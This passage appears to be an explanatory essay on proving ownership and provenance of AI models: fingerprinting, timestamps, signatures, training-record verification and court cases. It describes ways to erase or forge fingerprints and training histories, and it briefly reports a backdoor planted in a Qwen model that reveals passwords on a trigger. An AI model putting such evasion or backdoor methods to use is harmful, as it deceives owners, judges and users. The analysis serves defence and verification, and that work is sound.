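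1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to generate an encoder, a small separate network that turns a text into an apparently meaningless string.
2. The authority gives the owner the encoder and a set of texts, such as news items.
3. The owner trains the model to turn the encoded strings back into the texts, with some redundancy added. The encoder never becomes part of the model.
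4. In a dispute, a judge encodes one of the texts and sends the string to the suspect service.
5. The judge uses the redundancy to repair the reply, then measures how many word sequences it shares with the original text. If the similarity is above a threshold, the judge concludes that the service is running a stolen copy.

The judge uses a different text in each dispute, so forgetting one text does not help the next thief. The redundancy comes from a Reed–Solomon code, which also protects data on compact discs. If the code stores a message of n symbols in N symbols, the judge can recover the message exactly as long as

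number of changed symbols ≤ (N − n)/2

A 40-symbol message stored in 60 symbols survives changes to any ten of them. But the limit counts changed positions, so deleting one symbol near the beginning can exceed it by shifting all the later ones. The method then has to rely on the looser comparison of word sequences.

Xiong and colleagues report that the fingerprint worked 100% of the time on 12 models of up to 13 billion weights. They tried over ten attacks, including fine-tuning, quantization, paraphrasing the replies and deleting words from them. After attempts to erase the fingerprint from four of the models, it still worked 99.8% of the time. A key with a single wrong digit never worked. The fingerprint lowered scores on a set of language tasks from 60% to 59% for Llama 2 13B and from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B.

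They also offer a proof that nobody can reconstruct a linear encoder, the kind they used in most experiments, from a limited number of examples. The limit matters because, in principle, anyone who collects enough exact pairs of inputs and outputs can solve for the encoder.

A more practical problem is that the judge's questions are strings of hexadecimal characters, which few customers would send to a chatbot, so a host could spot them and refuse to answer. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 random strings of this kind without damaging the fingerprint, but they report no test of such refusals. Refusing unnatural questions completely defeated two other fingerprinting methods, RoFL and ProFLingo.

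The method also needs someone trustworthy to run the registration authority, and owners must register before release. The judge must keep the encoder and the unused texts secret, possibly for years, and must be able to query the suspect service without the host realising who is asking.

### False claims of ownership

A commitment can stop an accuser from passing off odd answers by a rival's model as planted markers. It is a published value that fixes the accuser's evidence at a certain date without revealing it, so the judge can reject evidence newer than the rival's model. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that an accuser can prepare false evidence before the rival's model exists.

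They worked with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An honest owner chooses a set of images to which only their own model and its copies should give certain wrong answers. A dishonest accuser does something else:

1. The accuser trains a model for some common task, using images similar to those that other developers will use.
2. The accuser prepares images that mislead classifiers in general. Changes too small to matter to a person can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and separately trained classifiers often make the same mistake.
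3. The accuser publishes a commitment to the model, the images and the wrong answers.
4. Somebody else independently trains and releases a model for the same task, and the accuser claims that it is a copy.
5. The judge checks that the accuser's model gives the listed answers, that the suspect model gives enough of them too, and that the commitment is valid and older than the suspect model. All of this is true, so the judge upholds the claim.

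The date is genuine and proves that the accuser had the images first, but it doesn't show that independent models would rarely give the same answers, which the argument for copying also requires. The accuser has made the evidence nearly as probable if the suspect is innocent as if the suspect is guilty, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Liu and colleagues tried this against six published schemes, with 100 images each. With a mid-range match threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on every dataset. One target was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service whose design and training data the researchers didn't know. It gave the listed wrong answers for 68% of the images, above every threshold they considered. The accuser doesn't need an equally accurate model either. In one test, a model with 71% accuracy was enough to falsely claim one with 86% accuracy.

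The main remedy is to have the judge generate the test images, so that the accuser cannot prepare misleading ones. For planted fingerprints, the judge must supply a new set before every release, even though most models never end up in a dispute. The owner of a model with natural fingerprints needs to commit only to the model, and the judge can generate the test when a dispute arises.

The judge can also let the accuser choose the evidence but check it by training several independent models and rejecting the claim if they also match. An accuser who can bring many claims might learn how these models behave and tailor the evidence to get past them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or making them expensive. Developers can also train their models to resist misleading images. In one test, this lowered the match rate from 94% to 33% but reduced accuracy by three percentage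 points. Such training also takes 3 to 30 times as long.

HuRef, a fingerprinting method for language models, has a similar problem because its result depends on which tokens' embeddings the examiner includes. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser who can choose the tokens can make Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama 2 7B without changing either model. A public rule that fixed the tokens in advance should prevent this.

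*FIT-Print* (2025) reports false claims of copying that exploit three other fingerprinting methods. Under these methods, innocent models scored about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so. *FIT-Print*'s remedy, summarised in a survey by Xu and colleagues, is to make the test produce a signature specific to one model, so that high similarity alone is not enough to support a claim.

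Chain & Hash has some protection against such claims because a hash selects each reply, but only if the judge requires more than two matches.

Service providers may want to fake a match to save money. A company can charge for an expensive model but run a cheaper one, if the cheaper one passes its customers' tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) calls this fingerprint spoofing.

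A thief can also add a fingerprint to a stolen model and claim to be its owner. Xiong and colleagues planted five more fingerprints in each of four models and could still detect the original. The owner and the thief would then both pass the test, so a judge would have to find out whose fingerprint was older.

### Weaknesses compared

The last column of this table lists what someone needs to erase each kind of evidence, then what they need to fake it.

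| Type of evidence | What erases it | What fakes it | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's writing or coding style | Disguise, or rewriting by machine | Imitation, or small automatic edits to code | Erase: control of the text before publication. Fake: samples of the other person's work |
| An AI model's writing style | Paraphrasing, editing or further fine-tuning | A model trained to imitate the target's style | Erase: the text or the model. Fake: many of the target's outputs |
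| Replies to ordinary questions | Fine-tuning, new system prompts or different sampling settings | Distillation, or forwarding requests to the real model | Erase: control of the service. Fake: access to the real model |
| Replies to specially optimised prompts | Refusing unnatural prompts, or long further training | Prompts that draw the same reply from many models | Erase: control of the service. Fake: freedom to choose the prompts |
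| Planted markers | Suppressing confident replies, blocking known questions, or training the model to forget them | Questions chosen to suit the suspect model, or a second marker added after a theft | Erase: the weights or control of the service. Fake: freedom to choose the questions, or a copy of the model |
| Similarity of weights | Very long further training; reordering, if the method compares positions directly | Test inputs chosen to favour a match, or an altered copy of the suspect model presented as an older model | Erase: the weights, and often a large computing budget. Fake: control of the test inputs, or the suspect's weights and a believable false date |
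| Random starting values | Overwriting the unused weights | Writing known starting values into unused weights | Erase: the weights. Fake: the weights, plus the seed and chip layout or a model to copy from |
| Signs of distillation | Further training, several teachers, or removing the teacher's name and habits from the data | Training on public text by the supposed teacher | Erase: control of the training. Fake: the same, plus a supply of the teacher's text |

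## Proving who had a model first

Most comparisons of two models give the same score in either order, so even a clear match doesn't show which team copied the other. Sometimes the files themselves contain evidence of which model came first. Quantization discards digits, so Mistral could have supported its claim to Miqu by producing 16-bit weights that rounded to the leaked ones. A judge would still have to check that the extra digits made the model better at predicting text, because anyone can invent digits that round to the same values. When the files don't show which model came first, the claimant needs a dated record of having had the model, or knowledge that only its trainer could have.

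### Dating a file without publishing it

An owner can use a hash to commit to a file of any size, even several terabytes of weights:

1. Combine the file with a long random number and compute the hash of the two together.
2. Send the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result as a receipt.
3. Keep the file, the random number and the receipt.
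4. In a dispute, give all three to the judge, who recomputes the hash and checks the authority's signature.

Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so the owner can't substitute a different file later. The random number stops other people from testing guesses, which matters when the secret is short. On November 30, 2026, during a panic over rumours that AI had broken common encryption, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had an advance copy of the Anthropic paper behind the rumours. He posted a hash of its title to prove it later. According to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026), it took the security researcher Michael Debono less than an hour to produce a title that matched the hash.

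It isn't clear how Debono found the title, but anyone could check a guess against the hash. Hashing the title together with a secret random number would have prevented that. The hash could show that Kobeissi knew the title that day, but not that he had the whole paper, and he never claimed to have written it.

A receipt for a model proves that its exact bytes existed by a given date, but not who made them or whether the holder had a right to them. Miqu Dev could have had the leaked files timestamped before uploading them. That receipt would have been genuine, and it would also have been the oldest if Mistral had never had its own copy timestamped.

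The receipt also stops matching as soon as someone changes the file. 152334H's 16-bit conversion of Miqu was nearly the same model but had a different hash. An owner therefore needs the receipt to show when the reference model existed, and a comparison of weights to connect the suspect model with it. Even then, the older receipt doesn't always belong to the original developer. If company A has a receipt from March and company B has one from June for a related model, A might still have taken an early version from B.

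Another weakness of commitments to secret facts is that a claimant can make many guesses. Someone posing as an insider can use many accounts to publish separate hashes of 200 guesses at a rival's parameter count, then reveal only the correct one. The judge needs to know how many commitments the claimant made, just as a judge of Chain & Hash needs to know that the claimant didn't search for questions that happened to match.

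Dates from the claimant's own records are much weaker evidence than a receipt from a timestamping authority. Git, the software that most programmers use to record changes, lets them give a change any date. An authority could be dishonest, so a careful owner can use several or put the hash in a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, which would be extremely expensive to rewrite. In the European Union, courts presume that a timestamp from an accredited provider is accurate unless someone proves otherwise.

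### Signing a model

A digital signature shows who is vouching for a file, which a timestamp does not. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. The tool lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list, so changing, adding or removing a file makes the check fail. Developers can use their own key or a service called Sigstore, which ties the signature to an account, such as a company email address, and records it in a public log.

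Signing is meant to prevent cases like the one The Hacker News (2026) describes. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal details in text. In May the security company HiddenLayer reported on a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, whose description was copied almost word for word from that of OpenAI's model. Its instructions were to run a script, which installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

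The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated those numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Hugging Face disabled it, and researchers found six more repositories with a similar script, some named after well-known models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

If OpenAI had signed its release, the impostor could have copied the signed files, but adding the malicious script would have broken the signature. The impostor could also have signed the whole package as Open-OSS, and that signature would have been valid. Users therefore have to check who signed a package as well as whether the signature is valid.

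According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to make this check before they test what a model does. They write in their joint paper that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." For example, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models that made it reveal a project's passwords only when a particular trigger was present. A test without the trigger would probably have missed the backdoor.

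Signatures do little to settle who had a model first, because a thief can sign stolen weights too. They also can't authenticate a leak. Nobody would expect the developer to have signed a leaked file, so a missing signature is little evidence of whether the file is genuine.

### Training records

Someone who steals a finished model usually gets only the final weights. The team that trained it should also have earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training), the training data, the order in which the model saw the data, and logs of the loss. Upstage showed logs and checkpoints when it defended Solar Open. But anyone can fake a log, so the judge has to check that the training described in the records could have produced the weights.

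Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer hands over the checkpoints, data and settings, and a verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints. Small differences between chips mean that the results never match exactly, so the verifier measures how far the rerun ends from the recorded checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved:

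error = distance between rerun and record ÷ average distance that the two moved from the start

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 2.00 and is 2.50 in the next recorded checkpoint. If the rerun gives 2.48, the error is the difference between the two results divided by the average of the two changes, which is 0.02 ÷ 0.49, or about 4%. If someone invented the record and the rerun gives 2.10, the error is 0.40 ÷ 0.30, or about 133%.

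Proof-of-Learning assumes that forging a believable training history takes a thief at least as much computation as training the model would. Researchers soon found ways to do it with less. Some created artificial training data that push the weights from one chosen checkpoint to the next, so that a rerun confirms a history that never happened. Fang and others (2022) exploited the fact that reruns take so much computation that the verifier can repeat only a tiny part of the training. If a thief has falsified 5% of the intervals and the verifier checks ten at random, the verifier will miss every false one about 60% of the time.

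### Checking what the model remembers

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed tests that use little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. They call the goal Proof-of-Training-Data because the developer must show exactly which data produced the model, as well as how much work went into it.

Their main test relies on the fact that a model predicts texts slightly better just after training on them. The verifier calculates

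memorization = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on the training text

If a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.50 on new texts and 3.45 on the texts it was supposedly just trained on, memorization is the difference, 0.05. If the training record is genuine, memorization should jump at the checkpoint that follows those texts and then slowly fade. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights they had trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in published models with up to a billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

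A thief might train a model briefly, insert the stolen weights as the next checkpoint and continue training from there. The weights then change much more than usual between those two checkpoints. The thief can hide this by inventing several checkpoints in between, and Choi and colleagues did so without causing any irregularity in the loss on new texts. But the invented checkpoints showed no memorization of the data they had supposedly just been trained on, and the test detected this using only 1% of the data.

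To stop thieves from using artificial data, Choi and colleagues make the training order depend on the data. The developer hashes every training text, then hashes all the results together with a random number r:

seed = H(H(text 1), H(text 2), ..., H(last text), r)

This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the texts. To write text that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger must know what the weights will be when training reaches that text. They can't know that until they have fixed the whole dataset, and changing even one letter of it changes both the starting weights and the order.

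These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when they use 1% of the data. The verifier can also repeat suspicious intervals, which takes more computation. Choi and colleagues say that their tests defeated every attack on Proof-of-Learning published by then, but don't claim to have proved the method secure. It can miss small amounts of undeclared training data. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist in advance, so it could verify a current chatbot's pretraining but not much of its later training. The developer also has to let the verifier examine the data, weights and code.

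An employee who takes the checkpoints and data along with the final model could pass all of these tests. The developer can guard against this by timestamping each checkpoint as soon as it exists, because a thief can't get a receipt dated before the theft. One receipt can cover many files. With four checkpoints, the developer hashes each one, combines the hashes of 1 and 2 into a single hash, does the same for 3 and 4, then combines those two results into one final hash and sends it to the authority. To prove later that checkpoint 3 was included, the developer reveals only checkpoint 3, the hash of checkpoint 4 and the combined hash of 1 and 2. With a thousand checkpoints, about ten hashes are enough.

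### The order of the training data

The finished model also contains some evidence of the order of its training data, which Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Models tend to memorize texts from late in training better than earlier ones, just as the latest writing is the easiest to read on a palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped and reused. If the developer shuffled the texts at random and kept the order, an examiner can take a sample of them and test whether a suspect model predicts the later ones better.

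The effect for any one text is tiny, so the test needs many texts. With 10,000 texts, the rank correlation between a text's position in the shuffled order and how well an unrelated model predicts it would typically differ from zero by about 0.01. A correlation of 0.06, six times that, would occur by chance about once in a billion tests. The calculation holds whatever the texts are about, because the developer shuffled them randomly.

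Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, which have 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. They could also test a text without access to the model that wrote it, but this took several hundred thousand tokens. They needed only a few hundred if they repeated the last part of the original training on reshuffled data and compared how well the different versions predicted the text.

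Unlike a similarity score, this result indicates which model was derived from the other. Suppose company A trains a model on shuffled data, and company B fine-tunes a copy of it. B's model will show traces of the order of A's data. If A had instead copied B's model and trained it further on shuffled data of its own, B's original would show no trace of that order, because A chose it after B's model was trained.

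The developer must be able to prove the order in which its model saw the training data. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could sort a set of texts by how well a rival's model predicts them and present the result as their own training order, which would produce an almost perfect correlation. Committing to the order before the rival's release would prevent this, as would using Choi and colleagues' rule for deriving the order from the data. The test also can't always distinguish copying from other kinds of influence. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run, which is also false for a model distilled from the developer's model.

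### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In one case, an unusual skill showed which team had copied the other's model. In late May 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that answered questions about images, and said it had cost under $500 to train. Users noticed that its code and settings closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Beijing company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University had released about a week earlier. Both models used Meta's Llama 3 for language, so some similarity between their weights was to be expected.

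The MiniCPM team then tested an ability it had not announced: reading characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts more than 2,000 years old. It had trained its model to do this using images that its members had scanned and labelled themselves. Llama3-V could read the characters too. The team reported that the two models gave the same reading for 87% of 1,000 images, while no other pair of Llama 3-based models in the test agreed on any.

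Their mistakes were also alike. Llama3-V misread 236 character images and MiniCPM misread 194, and 182 of these were the same images. If the errors had been independent, the models would have shared about 46. Some characters are probably hard for any model, which would raise that number, but the other figures imply that the two models also gave the same wrong reading for over 100 of the 182.

The shared mistakes show that the models are related, and the training images show which one was copied. If the MiniCPM team was right that nobody else had the images, Llama3-V could have learned to read bamboo slips only from MiniCPM. Distillation is an unlikely explanation, since the two Stanford students would have had to ask MiniCPM about bamboo slips without knowing that it could read them. In early June the students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

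MiniCPM's weights were already public, so anyone who downloaded them could have discovered the skill and claimed to have trained it. Having the skill therefore proves little about who came first. The original scans and labels are the important evidence, and a timestamp for them would have made the team's case even stronger.

### Numbat

Around November 1, 2026, an anonymous uploader called burner22 posted a Hugging Face repository, *numbat*, claiming that a secret Anthropic model was real but showing nothing that only Anthropic could have. According to its description, the repository contains a checkpoint from Anthropic's next large training run, with about 14 trillion weights in 772 files, from step 1,830,000 of roughly 1.96 million. The description also lists part of a training log among the files. Asked how they got the checkpoint, burner22 answered, "Can't say more than what's already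 in the repo."

The story spread quickly. The headline of 凤凰网's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) announced on November 3 that a 14-trillion-parameter model had leaked from Anthropic. The article noted that the claim had not been independently verified, but suggested that Anthropic had probably designed the architecture specifically for reasoning and writing long programs.

The first of burner22's four reasons to believe the claim is the model's name. Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in March, and burner22 quotes a comment from a file called prompts.ts: "Remove this section when we launch numbat." But that code had been public for seven months. According to Ralabs' *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI*, people copied it within hours, and prompts.ts was the most valuable file in the leak. Fortune (2026)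 reported another internal model name, Capybara, from the same code.

A hoaxer looking for a convincing name would have been at least as likely as a real leaker to use "numbat", so the likelihood ratio is about 1 or lower. A codename that was still secret would have been much better evidence if Anthropic had later confirmed it.

The second reason is that the architecture matches what one would expect of Anthropic's next model. But a hoaxer would design it to match, and the main parts are all public, including a kind of attention that DeepSeek introduced and Nvidia's 4-bit number format, NVFP4. Anthropic doesn't publish its architectures, so outsiders had nothing to compare this one with. It is also a little odd that Anthropic would, as burner22 says, use Nvidia's format to run tests on Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

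The third reason is that every tensor (a block of numbers in the model) is internally consistent. In NVFP4, each weight is a 4-bit code for a value such as 0.5, 1.5 or −3, and each group of sixteen weights shares a scale that multiplies their values. All sixteen possible codes are valid, so random bits decode just as well as trained weights do. burner22 also points out that the numbers "round-trip exactly", meaning that decoding and re-encoding them gives the same codes. This is true of any valid code, whether or not it came from training. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the code for 1.5 decodes to 0.015, which encodes back to the code for 1.5.

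The last reason, that the file sizes, tensor counts and index all agree, isn't evidence of training, because they would agree in any set of files written by one program. Nor is burner22's claim that the weights fit the accompanying code perfectly, since burner22 supplied both. Size isn't evidence either. Another Hugging Face repository, *leviathan 19t*, is listed as having 19 trillion weights and 9.5 terabytes, but every byte is zero. The site uploads identical blocks only once, so creating it took a few hundred kilobytes of traffic.

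None of these reasons concerns whether the weights had been trained. An examiner could have tested that without running the whole model, by checking whether related tokens such as "dog" and "dogs" had similar embeddings, as they usually do in trained models but not in random numbers.

Within days, the repository turned out to be fake, according to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới của OpenAI và Anthropic*, a Vietnamese news report. The tensors could be regenerated from file names, which suggests that a program had used each name to seed a random generator. The report doesn't say who discovered this or how many tensors they checked.

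If the finding is right, it is decisive, because a checkpoint more than 90% of the way through training could not consist entirely of random starting values. Anyone with the recipe can repeat the test on a single file without trusting burner22 or Anthropic.

### In court

Courts usually consider similarity together with evidence that the accused had an opportunity to copy. The best-known ruling on a model's weights comes from a dispute in Beijing between Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Yiruike. Douyin offered a video effect that turned people into comic-book characters. Yiruike's camera app, B612, later offered a similar one. Douyin sued, arguing that Yiruike had copied the model behind the effect.

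The courts found that Douyin's and Yiruike's models were highly similar in structure and parameters. Douyin had released its effect first, and Yiruike did not show that it had developed its model independently. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling that Yiruike had competed unfairly. The court relied on China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which protected Douyin's investment in building its model, so the result doesn't depend on whether copyright covers weights.

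The similarity between the models makes coincidence unlikely, and the release dates make it implausible that Douyin copied Yiruike. The lack of development records counts against Yiruike because a company that had trained its own model would normally have some. An honest defendant's best protection is therefore dated checkpoints and logs, especially ones from before the claimant's release.

Copyright cases in China and the United States follow a similar pattern. A claimant without direct proof of copying can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. The defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation. A very close match can partly make up for weak evidence of access.

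Proving that someone copied is not always enough to win a copyright case. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious entries in its directory to catch copiers, and four of the entries appeared in a rival's directory. The US Supreme Court still ruled for the rival, because copyright doesn't protect an alphabetical list of names and numbers. A planted fingerprint might likewise prove that a company copied a model's weights without settling whether copyright protects them. In the United States that is uncertain, because copyright requires a human author and training sets the weights automatically.

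Trade secret law can protect weights that the owner has kept confidential, but the owner has to show that the defendant obtained them improperly. US federal law allows independent development and reverse engineering, so how the defendant got the weights matters as much as how similar they are to the owner's. Access logs, contracts and testimony are better evidence of how the defendant got them than anything in the model.
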